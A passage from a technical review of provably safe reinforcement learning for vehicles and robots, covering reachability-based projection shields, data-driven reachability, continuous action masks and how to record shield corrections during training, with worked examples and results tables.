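No allowed action can meet the linear version of the first condition, so this is the only one left. An intermediate version keeps terms with up to two factors and encloses only α₁²α₂. The table, calculated from the printed coefficients, shows what each version does to the proposed action (0.3, 0).

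| Version | Corrected action | Distance from the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| All polynomial terms | (0.01, 0.19) | 0.34 |
| Terms with up to two factors | (−0.05, 0.24) | 0.42 |
| Linear terms only | (−0.99, 0) | 1.29 |

The linear version moves the action almost four times as far as necessary. It also changes α₁ but not α₂, which is typical of minimising a sum of changes. On a car, this could mean braking hard when gentle braking and a little steering would be enough. The example is strongly nonlinear over its range of inputs, though, and the excess is smaller when the nonlinear terms are small.

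The shield can still test each proposed action against the original polynomial conditions and use the linear version only to correct it if it fails. The simplification then never causes the shield to reject a safe action. It can only make the correction larger than necessary or prevent the solver from finding one.

The second way is to group similar conditions. The time intervals are short, so the same obstacle often produces almost the same condition several times in a row. Kochdumper and colleagues give the example

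1.1α₁ + 0.7α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3 and 1.3α₁ + 0.5α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3.

Each pair of coefficients differs from its average by 0.1. The two terms can therefore be larger than the averages suggest by at most 0.1 each, and the single condition

1.2α₁ + 0.6α₁α₂ ≤ 0.1

guarantees both. With α₂ = 0, the original conditions allow α₁ up to 0.23, but the grouped one only up to 0.08. Grouping also reduces the number of whole-number variables.

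The third way is to compute the reachable sets before the drive. Each set starts from a range of states, and the shield slices it for the current state. The approximation error grows with the size of the range, so the ranges must be small, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of state variables. But a car's motion does not depend on where it is or which way it faces, so in the driving model with four state variables, only the speed has to be divided into ranges. 60 sets were enough, while dividing all four variables equally finely would take almost 13 million.

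### Changing the action during a plan

The shield described so far keeps the action constant for the whole period it checks. This rules out manoeuvres such as braking first and then steering around an obstacle, so the shield would often find no safe action. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore divide the period into segments, each with its own action. In their two-input example, two segments give a larger reachable set than an action that varies as a quadratic function of time. A smooth function is more comfortable for passengers, though, because the action does not jump between segments.

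They can also add a feedback controller, which compares the car's state with the planned state and corrects the inputs during the drive. Disturbances then have less time to accumulate, which keeps the reachable set small. However, the plan cannot use the full range of steering and acceleration, because the controller needs some of it for corrections. In each case, the agent must propose the same type of plan that the shield checks.

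### Two thousand traffic scenarios

Kochdumper and colleagues tested their shield on 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners. They used the simulated BMW and traffic predictions from SPOT. Each plan was 0.8 s long, with two segments and a feedback controller, and the shield made a new plan every 0.4 s. The agent had trained without the shield.

| Agent | Collisions | Goal reached | Neither | Mean solver time |
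|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without shield | 10 (0.5%) | 1,907 (95.35%) | 83 | – |
| With shield | 0 | 1,925 (96.25%) | 75 | 0.043 s |
| With shield and grouping | 0 | 1,924 (96.20%) | 76 | 0.035 s |

In one scenario, the unshielded agent changes lane too early and hits a lorry next to it. With the shield, the agent changes lane just in time and reaches its goal.

The shield added 18 successful drives but prevented only 10 collisions, so at least 8 of the added successes must have come from drives that had failed without a collision. The corrections therefore did not make the agent worse at its task, which is the main worry about an overcautious shield. Grouping made the solver almost a fifth faster but reduced the number of successful drives by one.

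The agent already drove fairly well, and a worse one would need larger and more frequent corrections. The test also doesn't show how an agent would learn with the shield in place.

The guarantee still covers only the 0.8 s that the shield checks. With braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within this time only if it is going slower than 6.4 m/s (23 km/h). If the search for a new plan fails at a higher speed, the old plan has only another 0.4 s of verified driving left. The absence of collisions therefore also depends on the agent, which mostly kept the car out of situations with no safe action left. At motorway speeds, plans that end in a safe stop would have to be several times as long and would take longer to compute.

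### A model racing car and a drone in a tunnel

The F1tenth experiment tested the shield on a real vehicle. The agent had trained in simulation, again without the shield, on four maps that resembled the test course. The car detected obstacles with a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The shield enclosed the measured points in polytopes, planned 2 s ahead in two segments, and used the intermediate version of the optimisation problem. The car crashed into an obstacle without the shield, but with the shield it drove around the obstacle and reached the goal.

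The solver took 0.14 s on average on the car's own computer, during which the car moved at most 7 cm. A full-size car at 20 m/s would cover 2.8 m in the same time. The short horizon also matters less for the model car, because its fast speed controller can slow it from its top speed of 0.5 m/s almost to a standstill in half a second. The experiment shows that the whole chain from sensor to corrected action can run on a small vehicle. Kochdumper and colleagues report no collision rate, only how the car drove with and without the shield on this one course.

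In a direct comparison, the projection shield and RTS each corrected the same agent, taken from the RTS experiments, as it flew a drone between randomly placed boxes in a simulated tunnel 100 m long. The agent's action is a target velocity in three dimensions. Each plan ends with the drone at rest, so here the safety guarantee has no time limit. Over 100 tunnels, both shields intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps. The mean correction was 1.13 m/s with projection, about 7 per cent smaller than the 1.22 m/s with RTS.

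The comparison probably tested both shields in the same situations, because they intervened exactly the same number of times, which would be unlikely if each had steered its own drone. If so, the comparison shows that projection finds safe actions closer to the ones the agent chose, but not that the drone flies better as a result. Kochdumper and colleagues expect smaller corrections to help the agent complete its task, but they give no success rates for this test.

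The drone's planned position also depends linearly on the target velocity, so it contains no products of action factors that a polynomial zonotope could preserve. The smaller corrections must therefore come mainly from replacing random samples with an optimiser. A test with sharp turns would show the advantage of polynomial zonotopes over ordinary ones.

### Computing sets from recordings

All the shields described so far need equations of motion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) presents the Black-box Reachability-based Safety Layer (BRSL), which computes its sets from recorded data instead. The robot first moves through an empty space with random inputs while a computer records the state, the input and the next state for 500 time steps.

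To predict one step of a plan, the shield then does the following.

1. It fits a linear model to the recordings by least squares.
2. It finds the largest differences, in each direction, between the model's predictions and the recorded next states.
3. It moves the current zonotope one step forward with the linear model.
4. It enlarges the result by three further zonotopes: one for the disturbance, one for the differences from step 2, and one for what the robot might do between the recorded points.

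The last zonotope requires a Lipschitz constant L, the largest possible change in the robot's next state per unit of change in its current state and input. If two neighbouring recordings are a distance δ apart, the true curve between them can deviate from the straight line by at most Lδ/2, which is 0.1 when L = 2 and δ = 0.1. Selim and colleagues use a separate L and δ for each dimension because a single pair made the sets much too large.

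The paper's definitions of δ and L each have a problem. It calls δ a covering radius, which normally means that every possible point is within δ of a recording. Neighbouring recordings could then be 2δ apart, and the margin of Lδ/2 would be only half as large as necessary. The printed condition for L compares only the states, which would mean that the input has no effect on the robot. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) reuses the method for robots controlled by a language model and states the condition for state and input together.

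The more serious difficulty is that L is unknown when the robot's equations are unknown. Selim and colleagues and Hafez and colleagues both estimate it from the recordings. The natural estimate is the steepest slope between any two recorded points. That slope is an average over the stretch between the points, so it cannot be steeper than the steepest part of the curve. Noise aside, the estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, and an estimate that is too low makes the reachable set too small. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) describes such an estimate as a good approximation if the data are evenly spread. As the recordings become denser, the estimate improves and the extra margin shrinks towards zero. But a finite number of recordings cannot confirm the value of L that the theorem depends on.

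### Pushing two sets apart

If the predicted set for a plan touches an obstacle, BRSL changes the plan in small steps until the two are apart. It represents both as constrained zonotopes and solves a linear optimisation problem for v, the scale at which the two sets would just touch if the limits on all their factors grew or shrank together. If v is greater than 1, the sets are apart because they would have to grow to touch.

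Suppose a robot's reachable set extends 1 m to either side of its centre at 1.5 m, and an obstacle extends 2 m to either side of its centre at 4 m. The sets overlap between 2 and 2.5 m. If both were scaled about their centres by a factor v, they would just touch when 1.5 + v = 4 − 2v, so v is about 0.83. The unscaled sets are separate only if v is greater than 1. Moving the robot's centre back by 1 m adds 1/3 to v, so it has to move back by more than 0.5 m to avoid the obstacle.

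The shield calculates this rate of change, the gradient, for each action in the plan. An early action moves the centre of every later set, so the shield multiplies the effects from step to step. It then changes the action in the direction that increases v, brings it back within the allowed range if necessary, and recomputes the reachable sets. As in RTS, every plan ends at a standstill and the previous plan serves as the fallback.

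This procedure has no integer variables and can adjust a long sequence of actions, for which random sampling would be slow. But it does not look for the nearest safe plan. A gradient shows only which small change helps most, so the search can get stuck on one side of an obstacle when there is room on the other. Kochdumper and colleagues also point out that recomputing the reachable set after every change is computationally demanding, whereas their shield needs only one set for all actions.

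### The results on small robots

Selim and colleagues tested BRSL in simulation on a Turtlebot (a small wheeled robot), a four-rotor drone, a point moving in a plane, and a six-rotor drone in wind. They compared it with RTS, SAILR, an unshielded TD3 agent, and SECAS, which learns a linear estimate of how each action affects safety.

| Method | Turtlebot: goal reached | Turtlebot: collisions | Four rotors: goal reached | Four rotors: collisions | Six rotors in wind: collisions |
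|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRSL | 57% | 0% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| RTS | 52% | 0% | 66% | 0% | 2% |
| SAILR | 48% | 7.3% | 61% | 9.2% | 14% |
| SECAS | 53% | 0% | 59% | 0% | 7% |
| Unshielded | 42% | 48% | 54% | 59% | 63% |

BRSL was the only method that had no collisions in any test, including the one with the moving point. It also reached the goal most often, although the Turtlebot failed to reach it in 43 per cent of its runs. In the wind, RTS collided in 2 per cent of runs, so at least one of the assumptions behind its guarantee did not hold. BRSL had an advantage in that test because its recordings came from flights in the same wind.

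A run ends when the robot reaches the goal, crashes or runs out of time, so the goal and crash rates cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. For the unshielded quadrotor they add up to 113, so at least one of them must be wrong. The mean rewards for the Turtlebot are 86 for BRSL, 78 for RTS, 68 for SAILR and 63 for the unshielded agent. Raeesi and colleagues later reported exactly the same rewards on the motorway for their own shield, RTS, SAILR and an unshielded agent. The vehicle, task and reward function were all different, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the motorway rewards should not count as evidence until someone has explained it.

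Each time step lasted 100 ms. BRSL's computing time averaged 50 ms per step for the Turtlebot, 60 ms for the four-rotor drone and 72 ms for the six-rotor drone, compared with 101, 261 and 291 ms for RTS. For the drone in wind, BRSL's computing time had a standard deviation of 35 ms, so some steps probably took too long and made the drone fall back on its previous plan.

None of the tests involved a car. The Turtlebot's top speed is 0.25 m/s, and all obstacles stood still. BRSL assumes that the robot detects every obstacle immediately and measures its own state exactly. It checks for collisions only at discrete points in time.

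A car would also need far more data. Selim and colleagues found by experiment that 500 recordings were enough for their robots, and note that the number needed to estimate L rises steeply with the number of dimensions. If a robot's motion depends on three quantities, 500 evenly spread recordings cover about eight values of each. The motion of a car with tyre slip depends on at least five: its forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate, steering angle and acceleration. Covering eight values of each would take 8⁵, or about 33,000 recordings. At ten per second, the car could collect these in less than an hour, but it would have to skid for much of that time to spread the recordings evenly.

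## Offering the agent only safe actions

Action masking prevents the agent from choosing unsafe actions, whereas projection corrects them after the agent proposes them. Masking is simple when the agent has a short list of manoeuvres, because the shield can check each one. Steering and acceleration can take infinitely many values, so the shield needs a description of the whole set of safe actions and a way to restrict the agent to that set.

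### Checking a short list of manoeuvres

In their 2020 lane-changing study, Krasowski and colleagues let their agent choose between changing to the left lane, changing to the right lane and staying in its lane. The agent receives the distances and relative speeds of up to six vehicles within 150 m, its own speed and acceleration, and the location of its goal. The shield runs before each decision.

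1. It removes any lane change that would take the car off the road.
2. For each remaining manoeuvre, it generates trajectories of up to 2.7 s with different final speeds and sideways positions. It discards those the car cannot drive and uses a cost function to choose among the rest.
3. It checks the chosen trajectory, followed by full braking, against SPOT's predictions.
4. It removes the manoeuvres that fail. If none is left, the verified cruise control takes over.

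Once the car has begun to change lane, the agent has to finish the manoeuvre before it can choose another.

The mask itself is a list of ones and zeros. In their later survey, Krasowski and colleagues write the masked policy as

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ_b φ(s, b) π(b|s),

where φ is 1 for a verified action and 0 for any other. Suppose the agent would change left with a probability of 60 per cent, carry on with 30 and change right with 10. If changing left is unsafe, the agent carries on with a probability of 75 per cent and changes right with 25.

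The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. To keep each update small, PPO limits the ratio between an action's new and old probability. Krasowski and colleagues argued in 2020 that the mask leaves this calculation unchanged, because the agent only ever takes safe actions. The argument omits the denominator in the masking formula, which is the total probability of the safe actions and can change with each update. If an update changes the three unmasked probabilities to 40, 45 and 15 per cent, the unmasked ratio for carrying on is 1.5, but its masked probability is still 75 per cent, so the true ratio is 1. Using the unmasked ratio can distort learning, though it cannot make the car unsafe.

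### Five hours of motorway traffic

The traffic came from highD, a collection of drone recordings covering 5.1 hours of driving at six locations on German motorways. For each scenario, Krasowski and colleagues removed one vehicle from the recording and started the agent in its place. The agent had to reach that vehicle's final recorded position, about 12.5 s later. They trained two kinds of neural network, a plain one and one with a memory of earlier states, on 80 per cent of the scenarios and tested them on the rest.

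| Agent | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no mask | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Network with memory, no mask | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Plain network, masked | 0% | 75.4% |
| Network with memory, masked | 0% | 87.5% |

The masked agents also had no collisions during training. These counts leave out collisions that other vehicles caused.

The mask made the agents miss their goals much more often. Most of this loss comes from the mask restricting the agents' actions, not from poor learning. When Krasowski and colleagues switched on the mask for agents trained without it, those agents also reached the goal in only 87 per cent of the scenarios. Some of the missed goals may have been impossible to reach safely, because the human drivers sometimes followed too closely and an agent that keeps its distance cannot always end up where such a driver did.

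Masked agents learned in one million steps what took the other agents three million. But each step took 5.46 s instead of 0.112 s, so their training took 16 times as long. The agents also came to depend on the mask. Without it, they collided in 23 to 27 per cent of the test scenarios, because they had never experienced the situations it kept them out of.

The task in this early study was fairly easy, since the human drivers changed lane in only one scenario in ten. Krasowski lists later work on urban driving, where the shield uses sets of states from which the car can always brake safely, and on traffic rules for ships on the open sea. The survey also mentions a comparison by Wang (2022), in which an agent with masked manoeuvres reached its goal less often than one with projected continuous actions. This may be because three manoeuvres gave the agent too coarse a choice.

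A longer list would give the agent finer control, but with 20 steering angles and 20 accelerations, the shield would have to check 400 actions at every step. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses such a list and masks all but about five steering values near the current one to make learning easier. It does not verify that the remaining values are safe.

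### Mapping one acceleration

In the earlier slicing example, the car stayed clear of another vehicle if it decelerated at 0.2 m/s² or more. Suppose the agent can choose any acceleration from −8 to 2 m/s² and proposes +1 m/s². The safe accelerations run from −8 to −0.2 m/s², so the proposal is outside the safe range.

The survey by Krasowski and colleagues gives a simple mask for this case, which squeezes the full range linearly into the safe one:

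ã = (a − a_min) × (width of the safe range / width of the full range) + lowest safe value.

For the proposal of +1, this is 9 × 7.8/10 − 8 = −0.98 m/s². Projection gives −0.2 m/s², the nearest safe value.

| Proposal (m/s²) | After projection | After linear rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.98 |
| 0 | −0.2 | −1.76 |
| −2 | −2 | −3.32 |

Projection brakes no harder than necessary and leaves safe proposals unchanged. But it turns proposals of 0, 1 and 2 into the same action, so the agent cannot learn from the results which of them to prefer. If the agent explored the full range evenly, 22 per cent of its actions would end up at exactly −0.2. Rescaling spreads the actions evenly over the safe range, but it also changes proposals that were already safe. The acceleration a proposal produces then depends on the traffic. If the upper limit drops from −0.2 to −1, the acceleration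 produced by a steady proposal of +1 changes from −0.98 to −1.7 m/s², which passengers can feel.

The survey requires both ranges to have the same centre. The formula works without this condition, since it maps the lowest value of one range to the lowest of the other, and the highest to the highest. Enforcing the condition here would shrink the safe range to between −5.8 and −0.2, so the car could no longer brake fully.

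### When the safe actions split in two

A car is merging into a lane where another car is driving alongside it. The merging car can brake and enter behind the other car or accelerate and enter ahead of it, but holding its speed leads to a collision. The safe accelerations might then run from −8 to −2 m/s² and from 1 to 2 m/s². A linear map can't cover both ranges without also covering the unsafe values between them, so a mask that needs a single range has to exclude one of the two manoeuvres.

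With two or more inputs, a safe region can also be non-convex even when it is in one piece, for example when it curves around the actions that would cause a collision. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the safe actions form a convex set if the model is linearised. This result assumes that the safe states form a zonotope, but the free road around another vehicle does not.

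In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) extend masking from boxes to any convex set of allowed actions. A box limits each input separately, but a car's inputs affect each other, since harder braking leaves less grip for steering. They look for the largest zonotope that fits inside the set of safe actions, whereas an approximation of a reachable set has to contain the true one. In their simplest test, a point has to avoid a round obstacle. They replace the obstacle's edge with its tangent at the spot nearest the point, and allow only actions that keep the point on its side of that line. This keeps the set convex but excludes some safe moves past the obstacle.

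### Pulling actions towards the centre

The ray mask draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the proposed action a, and shortens the distance from the centre in proportion:

aʳ = c + (λ_safe/λ_all)(a − c).

Along this line, λ_safe is the distance from the centre to the edge of the safe set, and λ_all is the distance to the edge of the full range. In the example, the centre is −4.1, λ_safe is 3.9 and λ_all is 6.1, so the proposal of +1 becomes −0.84 m/s². Proposals between −8 and −4.1 do not change, because the safe set and the full range have the same edge on that side.

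PPO follows the policy gradient, the average of ∇log π(a|s) multiplied by the advantage, which measures how much better an action was than expected. The ray mask stretches the action space in a way that does not depend on the policy's parameters, so log πʳ(aʳ|s) and log π(a|s) have the same gradient. PPO can therefore learn, unchanged, from the action the policy originally proposed.

According to *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the rays also work in a non-convex set if it is star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from the centre to any point of the set stays inside it. A set split in two is never star-shaped. *X-Safe* (2026) adapts the method to robot arms and draws the rays from the arm's current position instead of the centre. The arm then stops only if the agent proposes to stop. Drawing a car's rays from zero acceleration would not work in the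 example, because zero acceleration is itself unsafe there.

### Choosing the factors of a zonotope

With the generator mask, the agent does not propose an acceleration or a steering angle at all. The set of allowed actions is a zonotope with centre c and generators G, and the agent chooses the factors β:

aʳ = c + Gβ.

In the example, this is −4.1 + 3.9β. The proposal of +1 lies 80 per cent of the way from the middle of the full range to its upper end, so β = 0.8, which again gives −0.98 m/s². The number of generators must be the same in every state because the neural network has a fixed number of outputs.

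Stolz and colleagues assume that the agent draws β from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The resulting actions then have the mean c + Gμ and the covariance GΣGᵀ, and the gradient with respect to the mean is

∇_μ log πʳ = Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(aʳ − c − Gμ).

If G is square and invertible, this is the ordinary gradient for β. If there are more generators than inputs, different factors can produce the same action, and the two gradients differ.

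A normal distribution is unbounded, so the shield must clip each factor to between −1 and 1. Without clipping, β = 1.3 would give an acceleration of +0.97 m/s², far outside the safe range. The gradient formula does not account for the clipping.

### Cutting off the unsafe part of the policy

The distributional mask does for continuous actions what the list of ones and zeros does for manoeuvres. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and divides the rest by Z, the probability that the original policy would have picked a safe action:

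πʳ(a|s) = π(a|s)/Z for safe actions.

If the agent's accelerations have a mean of 1 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², 11.5 per cent of them are safe. Truncating the distribution to the safe range lowers the mean to −0.69 m/s².

Because Z depends on the policy, the gradient has a second term:

∇log πʳ(a|s) = ∇log π(a|s) − ∇log Z.

In 2024, Stolz and colleagues left this term out because they could not compute it for zonotopes. The 2020 argument about manoeuvres also omits it. If the agent brakes at 0.3 m/s² and this turns out better than expected, the full gradient raises the mean, because the braking is gentler than the agent's average of 0.69 m/s². The strength of the update is −0.3 + 0.69 = 0.39. Without the second term, it is −0.3 − 1 = −1.3, and the update lowers the mean.

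The missing term is the same for every action in a given state, so its effects cancel if the advantages average exactly zero. But training uses estimated advantages, and PPO updates the policy several times with the same data, so the effects do not cancel completely.

### What the three masks achieved

Stolz and colleagues trained agents with PPO on four simulated tasks. The table shows the mean scores after training, where higher is better. The printed reward formula cannot produce the negative scores shown for the quadrotors, but the version in a later paper subtracts 1, which would explain them.

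| | Point and obstacle | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| No mask | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | – |

The masks clearly beat replacement on the first and last tasks, but the two performed about the same on the quadrotors. The walking robot's mask enforces a power limit, not safety. Any violation ended the run, so the unmasked agent learned nothing. When allowed to exceed the limit, the unmasked agent scored 2,178, slightly more than the agent with the ray mask.

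Training the walking robot took 0.35 hours without a mask, 0.56 with the generator mask and 0.96 with the ray mask. The distributional mask would have taken about 60 hours, because it draws each action by a long random walk through the safe set.

In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) restored the missing term. They calculate Z exactly when the set is a box and estimate it for other convex sets using boxes inside and around the set. To draw actions faster, they first sample from the original policy and start the random walk only if 100 attempts in a row are unsafe.

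With several obstacles, agents trained without the missing term struggled or failed to steer the point to its goal, while agents trained with it learned to do so. On the quadrotor, the exact calculation was far better for boxes, but for more general sets, PPO did slightly better with the old shortcut than with the estimates.

The 2025 method can also handle split sets by covering them with separate boxes and weighting each box by its probability. In the merging example, an agent whose accelerations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m/s² would merge ahead 86 per cent of the time and behind 14 per cent of the time. Stolz and colleagues did not test this part. Their printed formula for the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, also needs correcting because it adds the boxes' entropies without multiplying each by its weight.

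### Masks on a real car

None of the tests by Stolz and colleagues involved a road vehicle. *HOPE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a different continuous mask for parking. For each steering angle in a set, the program finds the longest step the car can take without hitting anything and limits the agent's speed accordingly. To find these steps, it compares the measured distances to obstacles with a precomputed table. The comparison takes 2.8 ms.

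In the tightest parallel parking spaces, one version of the agent succeeded in 97.5 per cent of simulated attempts with this limit and 23.4 per cent without it. Jiang and colleagues also tried the planner on a full-size car in an indoor garage, where it parked in three kinds of space without a collision. All the obstacles stood still, and the mask has no error margins for the car's motion, so these results come without a formal guarantee. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024), which clips a driving agent's trajectories to avoid detected obstacles, also considers only static ones.

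The parking mask avoids split ranges because the agent chooses the speed directly. For any steering angle, the safe speeds run from zero, which is always allowed, up to a limit. On a motorway, a car cannot drop to zero speed from one step to the next, so the safe range again splits into braking and accelerating, with a gap between them.

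## Training the agent with the shield in place

When a shield changes the action an agent proposes, the reward and next state result from the action the car actually takes. The learning algorithm trains on a record of each step, so the designer has to decide which of the two actions to record and whether to penalize the agent for the correction.

### What to record after a correction

Suppose the car is again closing on the slow lorry in the right-hand lane. Its action is now a sideways speed between −1 and 1 m/s, with positive values to the left. The agent proposes 1 m/s to start a lane change. Because of the faster car in the left lane, only speeds up to 0.2 m/s pass the safety check, so projection reduces the proposal to 0.2 m/s. The car drifts slightly within its lane, stays behind the lorry and earns a reward of 0.5.

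TD3 and many similar algorithms are actor-critic methods, in which an actor network picks the actions and a critic network estimates the total future reward. After each step, the critic's estimate Q(s, a) for the recorded action moves towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward plus the next step's estimate discounted by γ. If the reward is 0.5, the next step's estimate is 10 and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.5 + 9.9 = 10.4.

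Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record such a step. In the table, the penalty is the square of the correction, 0.8² = 0.64.

| Record | Action | Reward | What the critic learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 0.5 | A speed of 1 is worth 10.4 |
| Adaption penalty | 1 | −0.14 | A speed of 1 is worth 9.76 |
| Safe action | 0.2 | 0.5 | A speed of 0.2 is worth 10.4 |
| Both | 1 and 0.2 | −0.14 and 0.5 | A speed of 1 is worth 9.76, and 0.2 is worth 10.4 |

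With the naive record, proposing a lane change looks as good as drifting at 0.2 m/s, so training doesn't discourage the agent from proposing it. The safe-action record correctly describes what the car did, but it gives the critic no data for speeds above 0.2 m/s in this state. Its estimates for those speeds are guesses, and if one is too high, the actor will keep proposing that speed. The penalty makes the lane change look worse than the drift, but through a reward unrelated to how well the car drove.

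According to the survey of earlier work by Krasowski et al., Shao et al. trained on the naive record and Alshiekh et al. on the safe action, while Selim et al. added a penalty, as did Kochdumper et al. for a quadrotor. With a continuous mask, it only makes sense to record the agent's original choice, because the mask transforms every action.

### Algorithms that need their own actions

TD3 is off-policy. It stores past steps and trains the critic on them regardless of which policy chose the actions, so it can also learn from actions the shield chose.

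On-policy algorithms, such as PPO and the simpler advantage actor-critic (A2C), assume the recorded actions came from the current policy. They multiply ∇log π(a|s) by the advantage. For a single step, the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V estimates the value of a state. If V is 10 both before and after the step, the advantage is 0.4 with the ordinary reward and −0.24 with the penalty.

Suppose the policy draws its sideways speed a from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The gradient of log π with respect to the mean is (a − 0.8)/0.2², which is 5 for the proposed speed of 1 m/s and −15 for the executed speed of 0.2 m/s.

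| Record | Advantage × gradient | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | Rises, further from the safe range |
| Adaption penalty | −0.24 × 5 = −1.2 | Falls towards the safe range |
| Safe action | 0.4 × (−15) = −6 | Falls sharply |

The last row's result looks best only because the step went well. If the advantage had been −0.4, the same record would have given +6 and pushed the policy hard away from the only actions the shield accepts. For actions that the policy draws itself, the gradient of log π averages to zero, so an error that affects all advantages equally cancels out. When the shield keeps supplying 0.2 m/s, the gradient is −15 every time, so the error does not cancel.

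Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty wherever it works, and the safe-action record only for off-policy algorithms.

### Many proposals, one action

Projection turns every proposed sideways speed above 0.2 m/s into the same drift. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. These proposals all lead to the same next state and reward, so a perfect critic assigns them the same Q-value.

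TD3's actor learns from the slope of that graph. Its gradient is the average of

∇_θ π(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a),

where θ stands for the actor's parameters. If the actor proposes 1 m/s and Q is flat there, the product is zero and the actor stays where it is. This does no harm if moving left as fast as the shield allows is the best thing to do. But if the car would do better to stay in the middle of its lane, with a sideways speed of zero, the actor cannot find out from this gradient.

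With more than one input, the agent may lose only part of the gradient. If it also chooses an acceleration and the shield corrects only the sideways speed, Q still varies with the acceleration, so the agent can keep improving that choice. If the proposal also exceeds a limit on the acceleration, projection moves it to the corner where the two limits meet. Small changes to either proposed input then don't change Q, so the whole gradient disappears.

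### Part of the environment or part of the policy

A designer can treat the shield as part of the environment and train the agent on the actions it requested, an approach called the naive record. If the shield reduces a requested 1 m/s to 0.2 m/s, the agent learns that requesting 1 m/s in that situation produces 0.2 m/s. The learning algorithm needs no changes.

The shield can also count as the last layer of the policy. The critic then sees only executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how the executed action would change if the proposal changed. If Φ(a) is the projected action, the gradient becomes

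∇_θ π(s) · ∇_a Φ · ∇Q(s, Φ(a)).

The critic's slope at 0.2 m/s is now informative because the critic has been trained on speeds on the safe side of the limit. But the middle factor, the derivative of Φ, removes that information. For projection onto a flat boundary with unit normal n, this derivative is the matrix I − nnᵀ, which removes the gradient component perpendicular to the boundary. With sideways speed as the only input, Φ is constant above 0.2 m/s, so its derivative is zero.

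Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same in both cases. For A2C, every training update is also identical, because the critic estimates the value of a state and does not take the action as an input. The choice matters for algorithms such as TD3, whose actor is deterministic and whose critic takes the action as an input.

They show the difference for a quadrotor in one fixed state over 50 policy updates. Without a safeguard, the policy reached the best safe action. With the shield in the environment, the policy's action never entered the safe range, and even after projection it would not have been the best safe action. With the shield in the policy, the policy made no progress in the direction of the correction.

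In practice, the critic is an imperfect network, and its graph is rarely exactly flat where it should be. The remaining slope may help move the actor back towards the safe range. With the shield inside the policy, the actor gets no such help, because the derivative of the projection is exactly zero however badly the critic fits. The experiments are consistent with this. With TD3, treating the shield as part of the environment gave clearly better results on three of four tasks: balancing a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. On the fourth, balancing a pendulum, the two approaches performed almost equally. Several training runs with the shield in the policy never converged.

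### Charging for corrections

When the shield is in the environment, the usual remedy is a penalty of w‖a − Φ(a)‖², with weight w. Q then decreases beyond 0.2 m/s, so training pushes the actor's output back towards that value. The penalty also lowers the value of earlier steps that lead to a correction, so the agent can learn to avoid situations in which it will need correcting later.

A penalty in the reward cannot fix the shield-in-policy version, because the derivative of the projection still multiplies the critic's slope. Researchers instead subtract the squared correction directly from the actor's objective, bypassing the projection. In the example, this lowers the proposal from 1 m/s, but the effect weakens as the proposal approaches the safe range and vanishes at 0.2 m/s. The policy can therefore reach the edge of the safe range but not the inside. The extra term also does not account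 for later corrections.

Markgraf and colleagues propose to address both problems with a penalty critic, an additional network that estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties for a proposed action. The actor follows the gradients of both this network and the ordinary critic. If drifting towards the lane marking now will force a correction half a second later, the penalty critic can learn to attribute the later penalty to the drift.

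Both additions fixed the convergence problems. The penalty critic did better on the balancing and energy tasks, where the best actions often lie well inside the safe range. The direct penalty did better on the obstacle course, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. Merging into dense traffic is probably more like the obstacle course than like balancing a pendulum.

On every task, at least one of the two policy-version methods performed at least as well as the environment version with a penalty. This comparison somewhat favours the policy version, because it sets the better of two methods against a single one, each at the best of four values of w. Training the policy version also took 3 to 12 times as long, because every update requires differentiating through the optimisation problem. A driving shield has larger optimisation problems, so the simpler environment version with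 a penalty seems the better place to start.

A penalty can also do harm. It slightly worsened A2C's results on the obstacle course, and a large w badly hurt TD3's performance on the pendulum. The agent no longer maximises the original reward, and if it is penalised heavily for every rejected lane change, it may stop trying to change lane.

### Replacement, projection and masking side by side

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of intervention on a pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They ran five algorithms with ten random seeds each and gave all three methods the same set of safe states. From any state in this set, some action always keeps the system inside it despite disturbances. An action counts as safe if the zonotope of possible next states lies within the set.

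All the shields kept the systems safe. On average, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave higher rewards on the quadrotor than projection or masking, and it also needed fewer corrections than projection. The choice of record made a large difference:

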